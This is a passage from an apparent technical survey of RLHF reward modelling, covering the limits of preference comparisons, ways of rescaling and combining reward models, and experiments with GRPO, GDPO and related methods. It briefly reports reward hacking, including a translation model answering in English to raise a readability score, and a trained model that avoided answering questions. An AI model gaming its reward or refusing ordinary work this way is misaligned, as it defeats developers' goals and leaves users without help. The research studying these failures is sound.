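They also looked for such trade-offs during a DPO training run by tracking the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss after training than before. DPO normally starts with π equal to π0, so every comparison begins with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A higher loss means that training has raised the odds of the rejected response relative to the chosen one.

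Some of these cases are probably labeling errors. The 2022 contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is about what we would expect if each label matched the majority view 84% of the time. A policy that always followed the majority would then still contradict 16% of the labels. The 27% figure also comes from a single run, and we can't tell from it whether a policy that improved on all 100 prompts was achievable. It does show that average loss can fall while many individual cases get worse.

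Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons can't always settle such trade-offs. No algorithm given only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can select the most preferred policy for every set of feasible policies and every preference over policies that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory (Theorem 4.1). This holds even if the comparisons are noiseless and unlimited in number.

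The proof needs only two policies. Suppose the only feasible ones are M and C from the earlier example, where M is better on the medical prompt and C on the coding prompt. One developer prefers M because they think the medical improvement matters more, while another prefers C because they think the coding improvement does. Both agree that the good response is better than the middling one on each prompt, so they would label every comparison identically. The algorithm therefore gets the same data from both and returns the same policy, which is the wrong one for one of them. If it chooses at random instead, it still returns the wrong policy at least half the time for at least one developer.

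The data can't distinguish the two developers because it doesn't show how much each prompt matters relative to the others. The paper attributes the failure to ordinal data, but standard gambles within each prompt are cardinal and wouldn't distinguish the developers either. Asking each developer to choose between M and C would distinguish them, even though the answer is purely ordinal. Cardinal feedback supplies the missing information only if the numbers have the same unit on every prompt.

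For the same reason, ignoring the size of score gaps doesn't solve the problem. *GOPO* (2026) questions whether training should rely on reward magnitudes that come from comparison data, and uses only the ranking of the responses in the policy update. This protects the policy from gaps that reflect only choice noise. However, if every prompt uses the same reward for each rank, removing a spelling mistake can be rewarded as much as removing dangerous advice. Equal weight may be a sensible default when the gaps are unreliable, but it is still a trade-off between prompts.

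### Prompts as voters

Theorem 4.1 proves that an algorithm can choose the wrong policy, but it doesn't show how much worse that policy might be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify the loss in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* by comparing training to an election.

They picture a language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, learned in pretraining, and a rule that assigns a strategy to each prompt. Further training changes only the rule. The model has a limited number of internal representations, and it treats all prompts with the same representation the same way. The strategies are then like candidates in an election and the prompts are like voters, because each prompt has its own ranking of the strategies, based on the quality of the responses they produce. Prompts with the same representation are like voters in one district who have to share a representative.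 The problem can arise even when a single annotator with consistent values supplies all the rankings.

Their simplest example has three prompts that the model can't distinguish and three strategies. These utilities reproduce its totals and its Borda scores:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
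| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda score | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The Borda count gives a strategy two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place. Strategy C is never the best on a prompt but is always close to the best, and it has the highest total utility. The Borda count still picks strategy A, and so does reward learning when it ranks responses by Borda count.

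A reward model that can distinguish the prompts does no better. Suppose annotators are perfectly consistent and compare every pair equally often, and training penalises large scores. By symmetry, the three responses to each prompt get evenly spaced scores of s, 0 and −s. The totals are s for strategy A, −s for strategy B and 0 for strategy C, so A again has the highest total.

If strategy C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, every comparison would have the same result as before, but C's total would be 0.3 and strategy A would be the right choice. An algorithm that uses only the comparisons has to make the same choice in both cases, so no better use of the rankings would solve the problem.

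Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is a real-world counterpart of strategy C. Backtracking, in which a model stops to check and revise its work, lengthens answers to easy problems without improving them but can correct answers to hard ones. Models can't reliably predict when it will help. In a sample of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten problems, most of the backtracking served no purpose.

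To find out how annotators might treat backtracking, the researchers paired two correct answers to each of a set of mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one direct answer without it. The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the annotator. Under standard labelling instructions, it preferred the direct answer 78% of the time on the mathematics questions and 52% on the reasoning questions, where it chose backtracking 41% of the time. With minimal instructions, the shares for the direct answer rose to 94% and 70%. A preference for short answers explains only part of this, because the direct answer still won between 56% and 78% of the time when the researchers used the shortest available answer of each kind.

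The experiment supports one half of the analogy, that backtracking often loses individual comparisons. It can't test the other half, that backtracking has the higher total value, because it included only questions that both kinds of answer got right. Also, the annotator was a language model rather than a person.

### How large the loss can be

The general result, Theorem 3.3, applies to any starting model and any training algorithm. It assumes a noise-free comparison for every prompt and every pair of strategies. Even with this ideal data, there is always some utility function for which the best available policy's average utility exceeds the trained policy's by a factor of at least a constant times √|S|, where |S| is the number of strategies. The bound holds even if the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, so the loss doesn't depend on some prompts having higher stakes overall.

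A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and the model can't distinguish any of the prompts. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different best strategy. The trained policy's probabilities for these ten strategies add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them has a probability of 10% or less.

The same rankings are consistent with utilities in which the neglected favourite is worth 1 to its own group, the other strategies are worth almost nothing to that group, and each of the 100 strategies is worth about 0.01 to every other group. A policy that always used the neglected favourite would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much as the trained policy, which averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. With more strategies and correspondingly more groups, this ratio grows with the square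 root of the number of strategies.

The theorem also requires far more prompts than strategies or internal representations, and more prompts than the model could learn to sort in every possible way. If the model had a separate representation for every prompt, the bound would no longer guarantee any loss. Training could then assign each prompt its highest-ranked strategy using only the order of strategies within that prompt.

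These worst-case bounds don't tell us how well training works on ordinary preferences. The proof sets the utilities according to which strategy the trained policy neglects, and real preferences need not be so unfavourable. We also can't count the strategies in a real language model, so we can't calculate the bound's factor for one. Whitfill and Slocum ran an experiment with policies that differed on only three prompts. In 83% of cases, DPO trained on ordinary comparisons leaned towards the policy that the labeller preferred. That problem is easier than training a chatbot, but the result suggests that comparisons often favour the right policy, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee that they always will.

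### Whether known noise supplies the missing sizes

Theorems 4.1 and 3.3 assume that annotators never make mistakes, but real annotators do, and their mistakes carry information about how much better one option is than another. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that this information can be enough if a true reward exists, choices depend on differences in it through a known link function, and the link is never too flat.

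The method uses one fixed trajectory, meaning a complete run of an agent, as a reference. When the training algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the method checks whether all the reward functions that fit the data so far give it roughly the same reward. If they do, the method returns that reward. If they don't, annotators compare the new trajectory with the reference many times, and the method converts the majority into a reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in the reward can then find a nearly optimal policy.

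The number of questions for annotators depends on how complicated the reward function can be, not on how many trajectories the algorithm samples. It also grows as the inverse square of the link function's smallest slope. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.045 at a gap of three points, so allowing gaps of up to three points makes the bound about 30 times larger than for gaps near zero.

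Wang, Liu and Jin explain why they need both conditions on the link. If choices are noiseless and always rank three outcomes in the same order, the outcomes could be worth 0.5, 0 and −1, or they could be worth 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the best and the worst averages −0.25 with the first set and 0.25 with the second, so we can't tell whether it is better than the middle outcome, which is worth 0 in both.

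The paper gives an example with an unknown link, in which the best outcome beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these percentages, but so does a curve that is straight in the middle. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the logistic curve and slightly better under the other one. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, which would make the middle outcome better under both curves.) The curves disagree only when the chance of the best outcome is between 60% and 62%. We therefore can't be certain which option is better without knowing the link, but in this example our mistakes would be small.

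Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give another positive result in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. As the data grow, maximum likelihood then recovers the weights to the extent that they determine reward differences like those annotators judged. Weights on features of the prompt alone cancel out of the comparisons, as in the earlier toy model.

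Good estimates of the weights don't guarantee a good policy. In some cases, a policy based on the maximum likelihood scores stays at least 0.1 below the best average reward however many comparisons there are, because it picks responses that the data hardly cover. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a pessimistic estimate that lowers the scores of poorly covered responses. Their policy can pick the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so it mostly needs only the correct ranking of responses to that prompt. The weights could also guide trade-offs between prompts, but only because the model assumes the same weights and the same amount of noise for every prompt.

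These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems because they also assume that choice noise measures value in the same way on every prompt. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on this assumption. Noise may not track strength of preference at all, and they doubt that it does for reasoning. Even if noise does track it, developers have to know how in advance, as Wang, Liu and Jin also note. And even if developers know that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, they still need to know how its scores relate to value.

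The third reason is that the model can be written in two ways. The positive results take value to be the score r, so choices depend on differences in value. But value could equally be the strength p from the model's older form, so that choices depend on ratios. A response worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.1 on the same prompt 90% of the time, and a response worth 0.009 beats one worth 0.001 just as often. Votes determine the ratio of the two values but not their size, so the unit on each prompt could be anything.

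Theorem 3.4 relies on this freedom. Even if an algorithm learns every choice probability exactly, there are utilities between 0 and 1 for which the best available policy beats the trained one by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to the number of strategies. This is worse than the square-root growth in Theorem 3.3, although the algorithm has more information. The factor is larger because the utilities no longer have to add up to 1 on each prompt, so some prompts can matter far more than others.

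Theorem 3.4 shows that a good Bradley-Terry fit is not enough on its own, since the two forms fit the votes equally well but imply different values. A developer could still rely on the scores given separate evidence, such as a standard gamble, that value is proportional to them. In the earlier example, though, the gamble placed the middling medical response 80% of the way from poor to good, which matches neither the scores (a third of the way) nor the strengths (9%).

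### Adding a few cardinal answers

Zhao and colleagues also consider having annotators declare a tie unless one response is significantly better than the other. In the three-prompt example, strategy C would then tie with strategy A on the first two prompts, where the difference is 0.1, instead of losing. Zhao and colleagues expect this to work only for a narrow range of tasks, such as those where a response either succeeds or fails.

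They are more hopeful about a small amount of cardinal feedback. According to a result from voting theory, Acceptable Range Voting keeps the loss within a constant factor, however many candidates there are, if it can ask each voter for a number of cardinal values proportional to log²|S|. Each prompt is a voter here. With 1,000 strategies, log²|S| is about 100 in base 2, whereas there are 499,500 pairs of strategies. A developer would still need cardinal answers for very many prompts, or some way to generalise from a sample of them.

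The result also assumes that the numbers are true utilities on one scale. If annotators rate both the best medical response and the best program 10 out of 10 because each is the best available for its prompt, their ratings recover how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design and calibrate feedback that meets this assumption in practice.

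## Rescaling and adding separately trained reward models

Developers who want to combine reward models rarely have cardinal answers to calibrate them with, so they rescale the models' scores using the scores' own averages and spreads. Every such rescaling sets values of a(x) or b(x) that the comparisons don't determine. The rescaled scores share a scale only if some assumption about the responses holds.

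In the table, r is the raw score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of r over a sample of responses, either to one prompt x or to all the prompts of a task k.

| Rescaling | New score | What it equalises | What has to be true for a shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for the model | r − c | Nothing between prompts | The raw scores already share a scale |
| Centring per prompt | r − m(x) | The average response to each prompt | Average responses are equally good on every prompt, and the units already match |
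| Standardising per task | (r − m_k) / s_k | The mean and spread of each task's scores | Tasks have equal average quality, and typical differences matter equally |
| Standardising per prompt | (r − m(x)) / s(x) | The mean and spread of each prompt's scores | The same, for every prompt |
| Range | (r − min) / (max − min) | The worst and the best response | The worst responses are equally bad and the best equally good |
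| Quantile | Share of sampled responses that score lower | The whole distribution of scores | The same percentile means the same quality |
| Template correction | r − b(template) | A learned offset for each prompt template | The offset contains no real difference in quality |

### Moving the zero points

The 2020 and 2022 work set one constant per model, using reference answers written by people. A developer with one model per task can do the same, so that the medical and coding references get the same average score. A score of zero then means the same quality in both tasks only if the people who wrote the references were equally good at both.

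Centring per prompt removes b(x) exactly, because a constant added to every score for a prompt also raises m(x). What takes its place is the quality of the reference responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this made filters worse. They also tried a compromise that predicts a response's human rating as

a + b_W · (r − m(x)) + b_B · m(x)

If b_W and b_B are equal and positive, this ranks responses exactly as the raw scores do, and if b_B is zero, it ranks them by centred scores. They fitted the weights on half of the prompts and kept the top 30% of responses on the other half. Compared with selecting by raw scores, this changed the average rating of the selected responses by between −0.011 and +0.018 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the fitted weights gave no clear gain. This isn't surprising, since two weights for a whole dataset can't correct a zero point that is too high on one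 prompt and too low on another.

The method in *Removing prompt-template bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025) makes a correction during training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe it as learning an offset for the prompt template and subtracting it before optimising the policy. If the offset depends only on the prompt, subtracting it can't change which policy is best under a KL penalty, although it may make the updates less noisy.

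Corrections for length are similar, but they change the order of responses to the same prompt. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates a bias, such as one toward long answers, from the average score of responses of about the same length. It then subtracts that average, so short and long responses end up with the same average score. This helps if length is unrelated to quality. But if the best medical answers are long because they name the tablets and explain the risk, the correction also removes part of the higher score they deserve.

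### Equalising the spread

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers normalised scores by task domain when selecting training prompts. Adding new prompts to a training run had not improved the policy, and the researchers found that about 90% of these prompts scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy also exploited errors in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking, most often on high-scoring prompts. They therefore selected low-scoring prompts, after normalising the scores within each domain because the domains had different distributions. Normalising prevents a domain with low scores throughout from filling the selection, but it also means that every domain contributes its own lowest scorers, even if one domain really is harder than the rest.

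Standardising per task has another problem, because the spread of a task's scores includes differences between the arbitrary zero points of its prompts. Suppose the scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 in both medicine and coding, but the zero points have a standard deviation of 3 across medical prompts and are the same for all coding prompts. The overall standard deviation is then √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, for medicine and 1 for coding. Dividing by these numbers shrinks a one-point gap to 0.32 on medical prompts and leaves it at 1 on coding prompts. This cuts the weight of medicine by about two thirds, even though the zero points had no effect on the trained policy. Developers can avoid this by centring each prompt's scores before measuring the spread.

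The scale of a reward model's scores can differ even between nearly identical prompts. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) used 512 prompts asking for a polite but firm completion of "Thank you for your …, but", each with a different word, such as "bid", in the gap. Scores from a Skywork reward model had a different scale for each word, so the researchers standardised them per prompt before training a small network to predict them. They did this to make the scores easier to predict, which did not require assuming that a typical completion is equally good for every word.

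Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, standardises per prompt as part of its update. It samples a group of G responses to a prompt, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Both a(x) and b(x) cancel, so hurried annotators no longer reduce a prompt's weight in training. But any real difference in importance between prompts also cancels. If two medical responses differ by 10 points and two programs by 0.01, both pairs get the same advantages.

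The divisor also depends on how well the policy already does. If passing a test earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, then after division a pass scores about 2 more than a failure when 50 of a group of 100 responses pass, but about 10 more when 99 pass. *GDPO* notes that Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reduce this bias by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This preserves the reward model's units, whether those units are good or bad.

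A response's quantile depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Quantiles are convenient when a developer wants to keep a fixed share of a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose raw-score thresholds that kept 30% of the responses to half of the prompts in the HelpSteer dataset. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. A quantile rule would keep 30% of any dataset, even one where far more of the responses are worth keeping.

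### A trivial task with the weight of a serious one

Suppose one task is giving medical advice and another is writing an email sign-off. In each, half the responses are good and half are bad. Suppose also that the raw scores already share a scale, on which safe advice scores 10 points higher than dangerous advice and a suitable sign-off scores 0.2 points higher than an awkward one.

| | Bad response | Good response | Standard deviation | Standardised scores |
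|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0 | 10 | 5 | −1 and 1 |
| Email sign-off | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 and 1 |

A policy update would make safe advice 10 percentage points more likely and suitable sign-offs 15 points less likely. If the two tasks are equally common, the average raw reward rises by ½ × (0.10 × 10 − 0.15 × 0.2) = 0.485, but the average standardised reward changes by ½ × (0.10 × 2 − 0.15 × 2) = −0.05. A developer who standardises rewards per task would therefore train the policy away from an update that makes dangerous advice less likely.

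In other cases, standardising is right. In the earlier example, careful medical annotators and hurried coding annotators produced fitted gaps of 2.0 and 0.5 for two equally valuable improvements. Standardising turns both gaps into 2, which corrects for the difference in noise. A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a narrow spread comes from low stakes or from noisy annotators, and so needs outside evidence, such as a choice between policies like M and C.

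### Rules for combining scores of the same response

When K models score one response, the usual rule is a weighted sum. Rescaling each model's scores to a_k·r_k + b_k(x) turns the sum into

Σk w_k·(a_k·r_k + b_k(x)) = Σk (w_k·a_k)·r_k + Σk w_k·b_k(x)

As before, the zero points don't affect the ranking. The units multiply the weights, so setting every w_k to 1 still weights the models by their arbitrary units. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect for GRPO. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

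Other rules react differently:

| Rule | Adding a constant to one model's scores | Multiplying one model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect on the ranking | Changes that model's weight |
| Minimum | Can change the winner | Can change the winner |
| Product of positive scores | Can change the winner | Keeps the ranking but changes the size of the gaps |
| Separate threshold for each model | Can change which responses pass | Can change which responses pass |

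When scores are multiplied, the ranking can depend on where their zero points are. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while response B scores 1 and 3.5. The products are 4 and 3.5, so A ranks higher. After adding 2 to both helpfulness scores, the products are 8 and 10.5, so B ranks higher. Two negative scores also have a positive product, so a response that is bad on both properties can rank above one that is mildly good on both.

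### Ensembles and averaged weights

Developers combine several reward models for the same task into an ensemble, hoping that the models don't all make the same mistakes. The mean of their scores is a weighted sum, so the models' zero points don't affect how it ranks responses to a prompt. The units should roughly agree if the models learned from the same comparisons with the same loss. But a model that trained for longer can have larger gaps between its scores, which gives it more influence on the mean.

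Taking the minimum is more cautious, because a low score from one model is enough to lower a response's combined score. It requires the models' zero points to be aligned, which can be done by measuring every model's scores from the same reference response. But the minimum then favours the reference response, so the choice of reference can decide the winner. In the earlier example, one model gave the good medical response 3 and the middling one 1, while another gave them 10 and 11. Measured from the middling response, the good response scores 2 in the first model and −1 in the second. Its minimum is −1, so the middling response wins with 0. Measured from the good response, the middling response scores −2 and 1. Its minimum is −2, so the good response wins with 0.

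Adding a weaker model can also make the results worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined a Bradley-Terry model with a second model that predicts ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. On prompts unlike the training data, with a larger reward model as the judge, the pair did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone at choosing the best of n responses, although it beat two other methods for preventing reward hacking. The researchers think this happened because the attribute model was weak, having learned from much scarcer data. The relative weight given to log odds and rating points could also have contributed.

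Their alternative is to train both kinds of score together, as two output layers on one shared network. After joint training, the Bradley-Terry score did about as well alone as when they averaged it with the attribute ratings. Developers can then benefit from the ratings without combining two scales.

Weight averaging, as in *WARM* (2024), merges the networks themselves. If several models share every layer except the last, the average of their final weights W_1, …, W_M gives the score

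((W_1 + … + W_M) / M) · h(x, y) = (W_1 · h(x, y) + … + W_M · h(x, y)) / M

If reward models differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the mean of their scores, so zero points and units behave as they do in an ensemble. If the earlier layers differ too, the averaged model gives only approximately the mean score, and only when the models' weights are close to a common starting point. When the weights are far from that point, the average can be meaningless, because two networks can compute the same scores with their neurons in a different order.

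Neither method makes medical and coding scores comparable. Averaging 25 models adds no comparisons between medical advice and code. If all the models show the same offset between the two tasks, it may come from the pretrained network they share.

### The log-sigmoid-centred transformation

Wang and colleagues begin with what the trained policy should do and derive the reward from that. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response y_ref to the same prompt. The policy should write what the starting model would write if we kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy is

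π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

To control how far the policy moves, they raise the last factor to the power 1/β. The best policy under a KL penalty with reward u is proportional to π0(y|x)·exp(u(x, y)/β), so the two policies match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)). Their Theorem 1 follows: if the model holds and good means better than the reference, the reward that produces the intended policy is

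u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Subtracting the reference score removes b(x), and the log-sigmoid makes improvements worth less as the response gets better:

| Lead over the reference | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed reward | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.05 |

Moving from three points behind the reference to one point behind raises the rescaled reward by 1.74, while moving from one point ahead to three raises it by 0.26. In the earlier example, two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training now multiplies the odds of the better one by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, instead of ten.

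Theorem 2 extends the method to several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response now has to be good on all of them. Separate models give only the probability of being good on each property, so Wang and colleagues need another assumption: for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one property is independent of the judgements on the others. The probabilities then multiply and their logarithms add:

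u(x, y) = Σi log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y_ref,i))

Each property can have its own reference response. This formula breaks the tie in the earlier example. The response that wins 90% of the time on each property has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of being good on both, while the response that wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other has a 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 chance. With β = 1, training therefore multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by about 1.8.

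Independence can fail, for example if strict annotators mark down both properties together. That wouldn't change the order here, because whatever the dependence, the balanced response is good on both properties between 80% and 90% of the time, and the other one at most 45% of the time. But the order can change between a response with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 and another with 0.55 and 0.95. Under independence, the second is more likely to be good on both properties, at 52% compared with 49%. If the same annotators tend to approve of both properties, the first can be good on both up to 70% of the time, and the second at most 55%.

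The transformation also doesn't put different prompts on one scale. A response as good as the reference scores −0.69, so that score represents the same quality on every prompt only if the references are equally good. Unequal noise still matters too. In the example where majorities of 88% and 62% preferred two equally valuable improvements, if the weaker response to each prompt is the reference, the better response gains 0.57 on the medical prompt and 0.22 on the coding prompt. The transformation reduces the ratio between the gains from 4 to 2.6, but it should be 1.

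#### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, about 40,000 of each. They used half of each set to train a small reward model and half to train the policy, and repeated the runs with different values of β. For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and took the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. A network estimated this percentile for each prompt.

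A larger reward model trained on the same preference data and the language model PaLM 2 each compared the trained policies with the starting model. In both comparisons, training on transformed scores gave better policies than training on raw scores at every distance from the starting model. The policies also relied less on patterns that the reward models overrated, such as formatting helpful answers as lists or telling people to see a therapist or a lawyer.

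Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Centring alone changed nothing, as expected from the formula for the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than the raw scores, because it used zero as the reference score for every prompt, even though a score of zero represents a different level of quality on each prompt.

The baseline for combining the two properties was a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed scores did better than the baseline, both in training and in choosing the best of up to 191 responses. It did so even when the policy had barely changed from the starting model and reward hacking was rare, so preventing good scores on one property from making up for bad scores on the other seems to help in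 itself. However, this way of counting wins is close to what the transformation is designed to achieve. A company that would accept slightly more harm for much more help would judge the policies differently.

Wang and colleagues accept that the references act as weights, so developers still have to choose how much each reward counts. If the reference for harmlessness is low, most responses soon count as harmless enough, and training then concentrates on helpfulness. When a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best for the raw sum, Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. A reference response is at least easier for a developer to picture than a weight of 0.6 on an arbitrary unit.

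### Utility curves with a fixed threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take the shape of their transformation from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth most to someone who has none. Below a threshold τ, the score becomes k·(r − τ), with a penalty factor k. Above it, the score becomes U(r − τ + 1), where

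U(z) = (z^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log z if γ = 1

A larger γ makes further improvements above the threshold worth less. The researchers chose τ = 0, k = 2 and γ = 1 by searching on validation data, and applied them only to the harmlessness score. With these values, a harmlessness score of −1 becomes −2, while scores of 1 and 3 become 0.69 and 1.39.

They trained a model with 2 billion parameters and compared it with one that learned from the plain sum of the two scores. A larger language model acted as the judge. Leaving out ties, it preferred the new model 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. They also switched off each part of the transformation in turn:

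| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No curve above the threshold (γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |
| No extra penalty below it (k = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |

The curve adds little overall. Removing it lowered harmlessness by 10 points and raised helpfulness by 8, so the average win rate fell only from 63.5% to 62.5%. Removing the extra penalty produced a model that avoided answering questions. This is odd, because a smaller penalty gives harmlessness less influence and should make the model more helpful.

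The baseline also makes the gain hard to interpret. It used equal weights, whereas Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings of their own method, so some of the improvement in harmlessness may come from doubling the weight of low harmlessness scores. Because the threshold applies to raw scores, the bend could fall in a different place on every prompt with another reward model trained on the same comparisons, and a developer would have to search for τ again.

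### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues proposed a change to GRPO that, like *GDPO*, standardises each reward separately before adding:

A_i = Σk (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

A positive affine transformation of any single reward now leaves the advantage unchanged, and if K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Correlated rewards can still have unequal influence. Suppose three of four rewards come from nearly identical helpfulness models and the fourth from an unrelated harmlessness model. By the paper's Theorem 2, each helpfulness reward has a correlation of about 0.95 with the advantage, while the harmlessness reward has a correlation of about 0.32.

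Their clearest test is translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case it avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. A separate language model preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With separately standardised rewards, that figure was 68.8%, and accuracy and readability both rose slightly. For two other models, the figure was 66.0% and 53.0% under GRPO, and 76.8% and 88.8% with standardised rewards.

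*GDPO* adds a second normalisation over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. It argues that standardising the sum of the rewards, as GRPO does, loses information that standardising each reward separately keeps. Suppose two responses to a prompt are scored on two pass/fail tests, and one response fails both. GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or two, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two.

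The researchers compared the methods on tool use, where a model must call the right functions in the right format, and on mathematics, where it must solve problems in at most 4,000 tokens. All the rewards came from automatic checks, not from models trained on preferences.

| Model and task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool use | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
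| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME competition problems | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME competition problems | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Before this training, the two DeepSeek models had solved 29.8% and 55.4% of the AIME problems, with far longer answers. So GDPO lost less accuracy to the length limit than GRPO did, but it didn't raise accuracy above the starting point on this test. On tool use, GRPO without the standard deviation produced no answers in the right format.

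Other papers report similar benefits from normalising each reward separately. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains language models both to be accurate and to generate text in parallel, found noisier training and a lower peak without separate normalisation. *BalCapRL* (2026), which studies image captions, proves that adding rewards before normalising gives responses with the same total the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ, and that separate normalisation generally does not. Whether giving them the same advantage is a defect depends on the developer's aims. If the weights accurately express how much one reward is worth in terms of another, two responses with the same total should get the same advantage.

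Changing a reward's explicit weight can also have little effect. In the mathematics experiments, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, because the length reward was so much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this rule raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The rule needs a meaningful threshold for correctness, which an automatic check provides but a raw preference score does not.

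*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that separate normalisation still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other's updates. The weight on each reward is 1/std(r_k), which changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose two responses to the coding prompt score 4 and 5 for helpfulness, and 2.01 and 2.00 for harmlessness. Both programs are harmless, and the 0.01 gap is noise. In a plain sum, the more helpful program scores 0.99 higher. After separate standardising, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.71 and −0.71 for harmlessness, so both programs total zero and the policy gets no update from them.

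A developer can avoid this by dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the whole dataset, calculated after centring each prompt's scores. The noise on the coding prompt then stays small, and a point of harmlessness trades against helpfulness at the same rate on every prompt, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. That rate still depends on how much the sampled responses varied, so the developer has to decide separately whether it is right.

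## How well trained reward models compare responses across prompts

Centring, standardising and the other rescalings replace a reward model's zero points and units with new ones. Whether this helps depends on how good the originals were, which researchers can measure with ratings from outside the comparison data. Most of the evidence concerns zero points, and most of that comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, whose Poolwise test imitates filtering a dataset.

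### Keeping the top 30% of a pool

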